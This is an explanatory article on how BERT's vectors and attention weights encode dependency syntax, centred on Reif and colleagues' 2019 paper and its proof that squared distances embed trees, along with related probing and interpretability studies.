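# The geometry of syntax in BERT: the work of Emily Reif and coauthors

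## The question: how a network of vectors could hold a parse tree

BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Linguists usually describe the grammar of a sentence as a tree, but no part of BERT's design is reserved for grammar. Two Stanford researchers, Hewitt and Manning (2019), showed in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* that much of this tree can still be recovered from BERT's vectors. Oddly, the distances between the vectors matched the tree best when squared. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Reif, Yuan and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why, and to find out where else in the network grammatical information sits.

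Reif and her coauthors reported three results on syntax. A simple linear classifier could often identify the grammatical relation between two words from BERT's attention weights, the numbers that govern how information moves between words. They also proved that any tree fits exactly into Euclidean space if the squared distance between two points has to equal the number of steps between them along the tree. If the plain distance has to equal the number of steps, only a chain without branches fits. Finally, BERT's trees resembled the mathematical ideal but departed from it in ways that varied with the type of grammatical relation.

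The seven authors, then at Google Brain, posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in June 2019, the same month that Hewitt and Manning presented theirs at a conference in Minneapolis. They revised it in October and presented it that December in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers disagreed about its merits, and the meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) recommended acceptance because one of them backed it enthusiastically. Andy Coenen, Emily Reif and Ann Yuan contributed equally. The arXiv version lists Coenen first and the NeurIPS version lists Reif first, so "Coenen et al." and "Reif et al." in later papers refer to the same work. A companion blog post covers the mathematics of the trees.

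### BERT

The input to BERT is a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts with a vector that depends only on the token itself, its position, and which of two input passages it belongs to. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for the whole sentence. As a result, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers soon differs from the one in a sentence about loans. A word's vector at a given layer is called its context embedding.

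Components called attention heads mix information between tokens. A head computes a weight for every ordered pair of tokens, and each token's new vector draws on the other tokens in proportion to these weights. The table of one head's weights for a sentence is called an attention matrix. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each (144 in all) and vectors of 768 numbers. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each (384 in all) and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

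Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training data included no parse trees or other grammatical labels, so any syntax its vectors contain is a by-product of these two tasks.

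### Trees as tables of distances

Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" to show why syntax might help with predicting words. The grammar of the sentence makes it clear that the chef was out of food, although the last six words, read alone, would mean that the store was. A model that predicts text well should therefore favour a continuation in which the chef stocks up on ingredients over one in which the chef leaves an empty store to look for another.

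In a dependency parse tree, the nodes are the words of the sentence, and each edge links a word to the one it grammatically depends on. Each edge has a label for the type of dependency. For example, "the" depends on "chef" as its determiner (det), and "chef" depends on "was" as its subject (nsubj). The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. It can rank pairs of words in the opposite order from linear distance, the number of positions between two words in the sentence. "Chef" is 1 edge from "was", although five words separate them. "Store" is right beside "was" in the sentence but 4 edges away in the tree, because the path runs through "chef", "ran" and "to".

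A parse tree is a discrete object, while a vector is a point in a continuous space. Hewitt and Manning connected the two by describing the tree through the distances between its words. The chef sentence has 11 words and therefore 55 pairs of words. Given the tree distance of every pair, anyone can redraw the tree, without the direction or labels of its edges, by joining the pairs at distance 1. Points in space also have distances between them, so we can test whether a set of vectors contains the tree by looking for a measure of distance between the vectors that reproduces the 55 tree distances.

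### The structural probe

The ordinary distance between two context embeddings is a poor measure of distance in a parse tree, because the embeddings encode much besides syntax, such as what the words mean. Hewitt and Manning therefore applied a single linear map, a matrix $B$, which can stretch some directions of the space and shrink or discard others. They called the result a structural probe. A probe is a small model that researchers train on another model's internal values to test what information can be read from those values.

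If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the context embeddings of words $i$ and $j$, the squared distance after the map is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by $B$, and sums the squares of the resulting entries. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, the probe uses the average of their vectors.

Hewitt and Manning then chose $B$ to make these squared distances match the tree distances $d_T$ as closely as possible, over all sentences in a collection that linguists had parsed by hand:

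$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|.$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the sentences, $|s_\ell|$ is the length of a sentence in words, and $i,j$ run over all its pairs of words. The target for "store" and "was" is 4, so if the probe yields 5.2, that pair adds 1.2 to the error. Dividing by the squared length stops long sentences, which have far more pairs, from dominating the total. Training adjusts only the entries of $B$ and leaves BERT frozen.

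The predicted tree for a new sentence is the minimum spanning tree over the squared distances between its words, which is the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total length. A simple way to build it is to go through the pairs of words from closest to farthest, joining each pair unless a path of earlier edges already connects them. The standard measure of accuracy is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true edges that appear in the reconstructed tree. The chef sentence has ten edges, so a reconstruction with eight of them right would score 80.

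This test is deliberately narrow. Hewitt and Manning granted that a deep neural network on top of BERT's vectors would almost certainly parse better, but such a network could do much of the parsing itself. A single matrix, the same for every sentence, has much less capacity to do that. It also has to get all the distances right, including those between words with no direct link.

### What the probe found

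Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English, with its usual training, development and test split. They trained a separate probe on each layer of BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks, which process words in sequence.

They also needed to know what score a probe gets when there is no syntax to find. Their simplest baseline links each word to the next. Two others start from ELMo's bottom layer, which holds vectors for words without any context. One uses these vectors unchanged, and the other replaces each with a weighted average over the sentence in which nearby words count most. The strongest baseline passes the context-free vectors through a recurrent layer as wide as ELMo's but with random weights.

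| Source of the distances | UUAS | Correlation with true tree distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, context-free vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| Weighted average of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Randomly initialised network | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

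The chain uses no grammar but still scores 48.9, because nearly half of the edges in these English trees join neighbouring words. The random network reaches 59.8, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT-large beats the random network by almost 23 points. The last column, a rank correlation over all pairs of words in a sentence, shows that the match goes beyond immediate neighbours.

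One weakness of the comparison is that the untrained random network resembles ELMo, not BERT. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) provide a closer control in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They reran the structural probe on several models, including a close relative of BERT trained on sentences with their words in random order. On the development sentences, BERT-base peaked at 81.5 and the scrambled model at 9.3, far below even the left-to-right chain. So the architecture and the words in each sentence are not enough to produce the trees, which depend on training with real word order. BERT is still a good subject for this measurement, since the other four models peaked between 76.2 and 78.8, even though one has 6 billion parameters to BERT-base's 110 million.

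The average hides a lot of variation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large and two newer models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and found that the probes favour links between words that are close together. In simple made-up sentences, putting three words between subject and verb cut accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe is therefore likely to miss a link like the one from "chef" to "was", which has five words in between. Even so, the probes recovered syntactic links far more accurately than the models' raw distances did.

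Hewitt and Manning fitted a similar probe for depth, the number of edges between a word and the root of the tree. The squared length of each vector after the map had to equal the word's depth. Depth gives the direction of an edge, since the deeper word is the dependent one. On layer 16 of BERT-large, the probe identified the root in 90.1% of sentences, compared with 64.4% for the random network.

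They also asked how many dimensions the trees take up. They limited the number of rows in $B$, which forced the mapped vectors into fewer dimensions. For ELMo and both sizes of BERT, accuracy stopped improving somewhere between 64 and 128 dimensions. BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions, so the distances that encode the tree need at most about an eighth of them. They could not explain why the number was roughly the same for all three models.

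### Why the square?

Hewitt and Manning used squared distance between vectors throughout to match tree distance. They found that it consistently worked better than the distance itself, which is the more natural first choice.

The probe matches tree distance with squared distance, which seems strange because squared distance can break the triangle inequality and tree distance cannot. In a tree, going from one word to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. But if three points lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from the first to the last is 4, while the squared distances of the two shorter hops add up to only 2.

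In an appendix, Hewitt and Manning pointed out that training with squared distances does no harm to the trees. Taking the square root of every prediction afterward gives a proper distance again. Square roots preserve order, so the minimum spanning tree keeps the same edges and none of their scores changes. Only the distances change, so "store" and "was", which are four edges apart, should now be at a distance of 2 instead of 4.

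But this does not explain why the square was needed. Taking the root *after* training leaves $B$ unchanged, whereas training on plain distance from the start produces a different and worse $B$. Hewitt and Manning guessed that the reason might lie in the gradients of the loss, which determine how each training step changes $B$, or in how easily a given function can match the exact tree distances, but they did not develop the idea further. The gradients of the two distances do differ. As two mapped points move apart, the gradient of their squared distance grows in proportion to the distance between them, while the gradient of their plain distance stays the same size.

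Researchers still use squared distance. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, adopted it from Hewitt and Manning to study syntax, vowel sounds and a hierarchy of nouns, using text models such as Llama 2 and Pythia and networks trained on speech. In 2019, though, the choice had empirical support but no theory explained it. Hewitt and Manning left it to future work to explain why squared distance works better than distance and to find which function of distance would best encode a tree.

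## Reading grammatical relations from attention weights

Hewitt and Manning looked for syntax in BERT's context embeddings. Reif and colleagues also looked in its attention matrices, which were a natural place to search because attention weights and dependency relations both apply to ordered pairs of words.

### The attention probe

When BERT-base processes a sentence containing "the" and "chef", each of its 144 attention heads gives some weight to "chef" in computing a new vector for "the". Reif and colleagues collected these 144 weights into one list, the "model-wide attention vector" for that pair. The reversed pair, from "chef" to "the", has a different list. The researchers left out the special tokens that BERT adds to mark the start and end of a passage.

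They then trained two linear classifiers on these lists, which together make up the attention probe. The first predicts whether any dependency links the two tokens. It multiplies each attention weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is above zero:

$$s(i,j) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,a^{(k)}_{ij}.$$

Here $a^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to token $j$ when updating token $i$, and training sets the coefficients $w_k$ and the constant $b$. The second classifier predicts the type of link for pairs that have one. It has a separate set of coefficients for each type and picks the type with the highest total. Both classifiers use L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that reduces overfitting. As with the structural probe, success with such a small model would suggest that the attention weights already contain the relation in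 a simple form.

The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, which marks nested phrases, so Reif and her coauthors converted its annotations to dependencies with a software library. This gave 3.1 million dependency relations, and they kept the 30 types with more than 5,000 examples each. For the first classifier, they used equal numbers of linked and unlinked word pairs and held out 30% for testing. For the second, they used 300,000 training examples and 150,000 test examples, without balancing the relation types.

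The first classifier was right 85.8% of the time and the second 71.9%. Random guessing would score 50% on the first task. On the second, always choosing the most common type, the link from a preposition to the word it modifies (prep), would score about 12%, because it accounts for 17,797 of the 150,000 test examples.

The second classifier's accuracy varies widely by type. In the table, recall is the share of a type's examples that the classifier labelled correctly, and precision is the share of its predictions of that type that were correct.

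| Relation | Recall | Precision | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of a preposition (pobj) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 17,146 |
| Determiner (det) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 15,322 |
| Preposition (prep) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 17,797 |
| Possessive marker, as in "chef's" (possessive) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1,449 |
| Subject (nsubj) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 14,084 |
| Direct object (dobj) | 0.66 | 0.74 | 7,957 |
| Auxiliary verb, as in "has run" (aux) | 0.08 | 0.64 | 6,914 |
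| Adverbial clause (advcl) | 0.08 | 0.34 | 1,381 |
| Clause after a preposition, as in "after leaving" (pcomp) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 957 |

Rarity explains only some of this. The classifier found about 10 of the 957 clauses after prepositions, and it may well have labelled many of the others as ordinary prepositional objects, which are 18 times as common. But it also missed 92% of auxiliaries, which are nearly five times as common as possessive markers.

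### Is 85.8% good?

Balanced classes make the first task much easier than finding the links in a real sentence, where most pairs of words have no link. A sentence of 20 words has 190 unordered pairs, of which 19 are linked in the parse tree. If the classifier erred on 14.2% of linked pairs and 14.2% of unlinked ones, it would flag about 16 of the 19 linked pairs and about 24 of the 171 unlinked ones, so most of the pairs it flagged would have no link.

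One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers raised a more basic problem. An accuracy of 85.8% can be good on one binary task and very poor on another, and the paper didn't compare attention weights with any other features. Reif and colleagues replied that they wanted to show that attention matrices contain enough information to do these tasks far better than chance, not to outperform other methods. They also pointed out that attention has no obvious counterpart to the usual baseline for context embeddings, which is to run the same test on the vectors that enter the first layer. Still, they promised to compare their results with existing baselines. The October 2019 revision includes other material promised in the reply, but no baseline for either classifier.

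The most important missing control is a classifier that uses only the two words' order and the linear distance between them. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, which is why Hewitt and Manning's left-to-right chain scored 48.9. At that rate, a rule that labels all neighbouring words as linked would catch about 9 of the 19 edges in the 20-word sentence and wrongly flag about 10 of the 171 other pairs. On a balanced test with unlinked pairs drawn at random, it would be right on 49% of the linked pairs and 94% of the unlinked ones, or about 72% overall. A classifier that can use every distance should do at least as well, so the rough baseline for the first classifier is 72% or higher, well above the 50% expected by chance.

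BERT's attention weights also make it very easy to tell whether two words are neighbours. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that four heads of BERT-base put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five others put more than half on the next token. A linear classifier could use these nine heads to detect neighbours without any grammatical information. So the classifier's 85.8% accuracy shows that attention weights help to predict dependencies, but not how much of that help is syntactic.

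### Single heads and better controls

Clark and colleagues posted their paper five days after Reif and her coauthors posted theirs, and it includes several of the missing comparisons. Their first test involved no training. For each word, they predicted that its parent, the word it depends on, was whichever other word received the most weight from a given head. They also tested the reverse direction, from parent to dependent. For each relation, they used the best fixed-offset rule as the baseline, such as "the parent is always the next word".

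No attention head could parse whole sentences. The best one found the right parent for 34.5% of words, against 26.3% for the fixed-offset rule. But some heads were very good at a single relation. One in layer 8 matched direct objects to their verbs 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best offset. Another in the same layer matched determiners to their nouns 94.3% of the time, against 51.7%. Other high scores are much less impressive because a fixed offset also scored high. For verb particles, such as "up" in "give up", the best head scored 99.1%, but picking the previous word scored 91.4%. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the best offset 70.2%.

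These results also suggest why the second classifier did so badly on auxiliaries. The same head in layer 4 was best at finding the parents of auxiliaries, adjectives and noun modifiers, and in all three cases the parent is most often the next word. A large weight from that head is therefore a good sign that two words are linked, but it does little to identify the grammatical relation between them.

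Clark and colleagues then combined all the heads in a classifier much like the first one above, except that it has to choose one parent for each word from the whole sentence. It uses the weights in both directions:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,a^{(k)}_{ij} + u_k\,a^{(k)}_{ji}\Big),$$

where $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the parent of word $j$. A second version also receives GloVe vectors, which represent each word without its context, and uses them to decide how much to rely on each head. For "the" and "cat", for example, it can rely mostly on the determiner head.

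| What the classifier uses | Correct parents (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: the parent is to the right | 26 |
| Attention from BERT with random weights, plus word vectors | 30 |
| Linear distance plus word vectors | 58 |
| BERT's attention alone | 61 |
| BERT's attention plus word vectors | 77 |

The random-weights control keeps BERT's trained word and position vectors but randomizes all its other weights. Its score of 30 shows that the classifier can't reach 77 without trained attention. The control that uses word vectors and linear distance is harder to beat, and attention plus word vectors beats it by 19 points. This is the best evidence from 2019 that BERT's attention contains syntax beyond what word identity and distance provide. Attention alone beats the same control by only 3 points, but it does so without word vectors.

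Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the single-head test on BERT-large and on RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more data. They used a different collection of parsed English and ignored the direction of links. BERT's best head for direct objects scored 86.4%, very close to the earlier result. The best fixed offset scored 40.5%, and a randomly initialised BERT scored 12.9%. For adjectives, the best head beat the fixed offset by only about 5 points.

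Htut and colleagues also tried to build a complete tree from each head by finding the spanning tree with the greatest total attention. The resulting trees were only slightly better than a simple chain, even though the method was given the correct root of each tree. They concluded that some of BERT's heads specialize in particular relations, but no single head parses whole sentences. This fits with the attention probe, which needs to combine heads. RoBERTa's results show why any one of these scores can mislead. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, yet its best head for direct objects scored only 69.3%. When the links came from spanning trees instead, it did better than BERT on all four relations compared.

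Word pairs that often occur together are another source of misleading scores. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, found that many heads with high syntax scores also connect frequent word pairs that have no grammatical relation. They built two sets of false examples, one by changing a word's form to make the sentence ungrammatical ("introduced legislation" became "introduction legislation") and one by pairing words at random. They then reranked BERT's heads, penalizing those that responded to the false examples. The newly chosen heads were about 9 percentage points better at recovering relations between words that rarely occur together. Reif and her coauthors had no such control either, so frequent word pairs may have contributed to their accuracies.

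### Does the model use these heads?

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show whether the model relies on the heads when it predicts words. To find out, researchers have to change the heads and see how the predictions change. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, and found that only 19% used this kind of intervention.

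Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a direct test on GPT-2 small, which predicts text from left to right. Earlier researchers had identified four heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen gave the model openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. They scaled the result so that 1 means the model behaves as if "woman" were the only noun, and 0 as if "window" were.

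GPT-2 normally scored 0.94. When they forced all four heads to attend only to the window, the score fell to 0.72, still clearly favoring the woman. Doing the same to four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of their simulations, too often to conclude that the subject heads were special. On a second measure, which covers every possible next word, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations, a significant difference. The subject heads probably have some influence, but GPT-2 can evidently identify the subject without them.

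Timkey and Linzen suggest redundancy as one explanation. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a test on a much smaller transformer, with two layers and one head per layer, trained on artificial sentences without the redundant clues of ordinary English. In three training runs, blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer cut accuracy on subject-verb agreement to about 50%, which is chance. In a fourth run, only blocking it in both layers had this effect.

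Their other suggestion is that syntactic heads matter during training and later become leftovers. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, had already found evidence for the first part. They trained BERT-base from scratch several times and saw syntactic heads appear abruptly, followed by a jump in accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. When they penalized attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, this jump did not occur. The penalty discourages all attention between those words, though, whatever the model would have used it for. Rewarding attention between grammatically linked words throughout training helped at first but made the model worse in the end.

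In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. In the one-billion-parameter model, two attention heads controlled agreement early on, and a different head later took over while accuracy stayed high. By the end of training, that head and 18 neurons carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural.

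This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, perhaps because the two studies chose their heads differently. Timkey and Linzen tested heads that earlier work had picked for their attention patterns. Yao and colleagues picked heads by how the verb changed when they replaced each head's output with either its average or its output for a sentence whose subject had the other number. Yao and colleagues also tested singular and plural, which is simpler than judging whether a woman or a window is more likely to be dusty. Attention patterns like those the attention probe uses are therefore an uncertain guide to which heads matter.

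Choosing heads by their effects has worked for other constructions too. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes much earlier. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) traced such links in the same Pythia model largely to 3 of its 128 heads, which were shared across seven different constructions. Amplifying these heads' output generally improved accuracy on BLiMP sentences with such links, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. The amplification also helped with subject-verb agreement, but only when other words separated the subject from the verb. They found no comparable shared set of heads for words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such as a negation.

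How much syntactic processing is concentrated in single heads also depends on the model and the task. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that individual heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse can steer a translation toward the target language's syntax, while in mGPT, another multilingual model, the mechanism is more spread out. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (2026) examines syntactic transformations of sentences and reports that switching off components one at a time revealed no single indispensable head. Attention accounted for 35% of the total effect and feed-forward blocks for the other 65%. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, so they have no attention weights to probe.

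## Why squared distance suits trees

Hewitt and Manning had left open why squared distance fits parse trees better than plain distance. Reif and colleagues answered this by working out which powers of distance can reproduce every tree exactly.

### Plain distance fails at the first branch

In a tree whose root R has three children, A, B and C, each child is 1 edge from the root and any two children are 2 edges apart. No four points in Euclidean space can have exactly these distances, whatever the number of dimensions. If A and B are 2 apart and R is 1 from both, R must be the midpoint between them, because the path from A to B through any point off the straight line is longer than 2. So B lies directly opposite A, as seen from R. By the same reasoning, C also lies directly opposite A. B and C would then be the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

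This rules out most sentences. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "chef" has edges to "the", "ran" and "was", and these four words have the distances above. Edge direction doesn't affect distance, so we can treat "chef" as the root. Only chains fit, because a tree with no such branch is a chain.

Reif and her coauthors therefore considered other powers of the distance. In a power-p embedding, each node $x$ of the tree gets a point $f(x)$ such that, for every pair of nodes,

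$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^p = d(x,y),$$

where $d$ is the tree distance. Plain distance is the case p = 1. They called the case p = 2 a Pythagorean embedding.

### One perpendicular step per edge

Their Theorem 1 states that any tree with $n$ nodes has a Pythagorean embedding in $n-1$ dimensions. The proof is a recipe. Put the root at the origin, and give each of the $n-1$ edges its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Then place every node one unit away from its parent, in the direction of the edge between them:

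$$f(\text{root})=0,\qquad f(t_i)=f(\text{parent}(t_i))+e_i.$$

The path between two nodes goes up to their nearest shared ancestor and back down, and crosses no edge twice. A path with $m$ edges consists of $m$ unit steps at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from start to finish is $1+1+\dots+1=m$, which is the tree distance.

For the four words above, this gives corners of a cube:

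| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| chef | (0, 0, 0) |
| the | (1, 0, 0) |
| ran | (0, 1, 0) |
| was | (0, 0, 1) |

"The" and "ran" differ by (1, −1, 0), which has squared length 2, and they are 2 edges apart in the tree. Adding "to" and "store" takes two more dimensions, which puts "store" at (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) and "was" at (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 4, and they are 4 edges apart.

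This is the only possible shape, because the distances between all pairs of points determine an arrangement completely, apart from rotating, reflecting or shifting it. In *Dependency parsing with structure preserving embeddings*, Kádár, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved directly that squared distances match the tree only if all the steps have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

Squared distance can break the triangle inequality, but only when three points form an obtuse angle. Layer and Rhodes (2016) showed in *Phylogenetic Trees and Euclidean Embeddings* that a Pythagorean embedding of a tree contains no obtuse angles, so its squared distances obey the inequality.

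Layer and Rhodes also proved that $n$ nodes placed in this way always span exactly $n-1$ dimensions, so a sentence of 20 words needs 19. The structural probe's accuracy levels off at about 64 dimensions. An exact tree in 64 dimensions can have at most 65 words, which is enough for almost any sentence.

In their companion blog post, Reif and her coauthors extended the theorem to trees whose edges have different weights, where the distance between two nodes is the sum of the weights along the path. The step for an edge of weight $w$ has length $\sqrt{w}$, so it adds $w$ to the squared distance. For example, an edge of weight 2.25 gets a step of length 1.5. This version is useful for BERT because the tree edges in its embeddings vary in length.

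### Why not another power?

By Theorem 2, for any p below 2, some tree has no power-p embedding. Powers below 1 fail even on a chain of three nodes. The two ends would have to be $2^{1/p}$ apart, which is more than 2, but they can be at most 2 apart because each is at distance 1 from the middle.

Between 1 and 2, the trouble comes from nodes with many children. Put the root at the origin, so that its $k$ children are unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$. Any two children are 2 edges apart, so their points must be $2^{1/p}$ apart. But there is a limit to how far apart $k$ unit vectors can all be. The squared length of their sum can't be negative:

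$$\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = k+\sum_{i\neq j} v_i\cdot v_j \;\ge\; 0.$$

The last sum has $k(k-1)$ terms, so their average is at least $-1/(k-1)$. At least one pair of vectors therefore has a dot product of at least $-1/(k-1)$, and the distance between them is at most $\sqrt{2+2/(k-1)}$.

At p = 1.5, the children must be 1.587 apart. With five children, some pair is at most 1.581 apart, so the tree doesn't fit. As the number of children grows, this limit falls towards $\sqrt2\approx1.414$, the distance that p = 2 requires. Every smaller power requires a larger distance, so a tree doesn't fit if a node has enough children.

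This makes 2 the smallest power that works for all trees, but parse trees are a restricted set. A root with four children can still be embedded at p = 1.5. At p = 1.9, this argument excludes only roots with at least 28 children, and few words in real sentences have close to that many dependents. Deeper trees may fail with fewer children, but the theorem doesn't exclude a power slightly below 2 for sentences of ordinary size.

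Trees also have a power-p embedding for every p above 2. Isaac Schoenberg showed in the 1930s that a set of distances with a power-p embedding also has one for every larger power. Reif and colleagues knew of no simple description of the shapes these higher powers produce. Very high powers are too permissive to be interesting, because they work for distances that don't come from a tree. Deza and Maehara (1990), in *Metric transforms and Euclidean embeddings*, proved a result implying that *any* table of distances between $n$ points has a power-p embedding once p is at least $n/0.72$. For the 11 words of the chef sentence, that is about 15.3.

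Squared distance (p = 2) can also fit graphs that aren't trees. A textbook chapter, *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces*, gives two examples of four points whose distances don't fit in any Euclidean space. One is the root with three children, and the other is a loop of four points, with distance counted along the loop. If the loop's points are placed at the corners of a unit square, neighboring corners have squared distance 1 and opposite corners have squared distance 2, which match the distances along the loop. A good fit to squared distance therefore isn't by itself a sign of a tree.

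### Random steps nearly work

To give every edge its own perpendicular direction, a network would need some way to coordinate the directions. Reif and her coauthors pointed out that random directions work almost as well, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In a random branch embedding, each node's position is its parent's position plus a random vector whose $d$ coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. When $d$ is large, this vector has length close to 1.

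They also described a way to reach this arrangement gradually. Each node starts at a random position and has a fixed random vector. It then moves repeatedly towards its parent's position plus its own vector. Each move uses only local information, so a network that updates its vectors layer by layer might be able to do something similar. But the procedure requires knowing each node's parent, and finding the parents is most of the work of parsing. The paper doesn't test whether BERT does anything like this.

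A NeurIPS reviewer had asked for more rigour in the remarks after Theorem 1, and the authors added Theorem 3, which says how accurate the random version is. Suppose two nodes are $m$ edges apart. The difference between their positions is a sum of $m$ independent random vectors, some with a minus sign, so each of its coordinates is normal with variance $m/d$. The squared distance is therefore

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2=\frac{m}{d}\,\big(Z_1^2+\dots+Z_d^2\big),$$

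where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. Each $Z_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum in brackets has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. Multiplying by $m/d$ gives

$$\text{mean}=m,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=m\sqrt{2/d}.$$

The mean matches the paper's, but the standard deviation doesn't. Reif and colleagues give $\sqrt{m/2k}$, but their theorem never defines $k$. Even if $k$ is the dimension $d$, the formula doesn't follow from their proof and is too small by a factor of $2\sqrt m$. Their conclusion still holds, because the error shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

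The correction matters more in small spaces. For words 4 edges apart, the standard deviation is about 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions, the full width of BERT-large, so with random steps a distance of 4 would almost never be confused with a distance of 3. The standard deviation rises to about 0.71 in 64 dimensions, the size that Vigneaux and colleagues used for all their probes. A pair 4 edges apart would then look closer than a pair 3 edges apart roughly one time in eight, if the two paths share no edges. Purely random steps within the probe's subspace would therefore reproduce the tree's distances only roughly.

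### Earlier versions in mathematics and biology

The theorem was not new, and Reif and colleagues credited Maehara's *Euclidean embeddings of finite metric spaces* (2013) with independent versions of Theorems 1 and 2. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the mathematics in Reif and colleagues' paper was sound but not especially novel or interesting in itself, and valued it for what it added to Hewitt and Manning's finding.

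Biologists had come across the same embedding in phylogenetic trees, which show how species are related. In 2011, de Vienne and colleagues noticed that the square roots of the distances in such a tree always fit into Euclidean space. Their argument relied on a model of how traits drift along the branches, and it wrongly treated two matrices as equal. Layer and Rhodes replaced it with a direct proof, using one axis per edge and a step equal to the square root of the edge's length, as in the weighted version above. More recently, *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) applied a similar construction to decision trees, machine learning models that sort data through a series of yes-or-no questions.

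Layer and Rhodes also showed that if the parts of the tree connecting two groups of nodes share no edge, the groups lie in perpendicular subspaces. In an exact embedding of the chef sentence, every line between two words of "was out of food" would therefore be perpendicular to every line between two words of "who ran to the store".

### What the theorem doesn't explain

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that Theorem 1 covers only one tree at a time. The same words would need a different arrangement in a sentence with a different structure, yet the structural probe uses one matrix for all sentences. Reif and colleagues replied that BERT's embeddings depend on context, so their geometry reflects the syntax of the whole sentence.

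That accounts for the reuse of words, since "chef" can take a different position in every sentence, but it doesn't explain why a single matrix works for all of them. The theorem would allow BERT to keep each sentence's tree in a different part of its space, and then no one map to 64 dimensions would recover them all. Perhaps a single matrix works because later layers apply the same weights to every sentence, so they could more easily use a tree that is always in the same place. The directions in the tree are consistent too. Theorem 1 allows any set of perpendicular directions, but Diego-Simón (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, found that the direction between two linked words indicates the type of their relation.

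The failure of plain distance also matters less than it seems, because the probe only needs an approximation. If a root has any number of children, each one unit from the root and at right angles to the others, the distances from the root are exactly right. The distances between children are about 1.41 instead of 2, so they are too short by a factor of about 1.41. With three children, spacing them evenly around a circle reduces the worst error to a factor of about 1.15. For trees in general, *Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees* (1998) proves that the worst factor needs to grow no faster than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of nodes, which grows extremely slowly.

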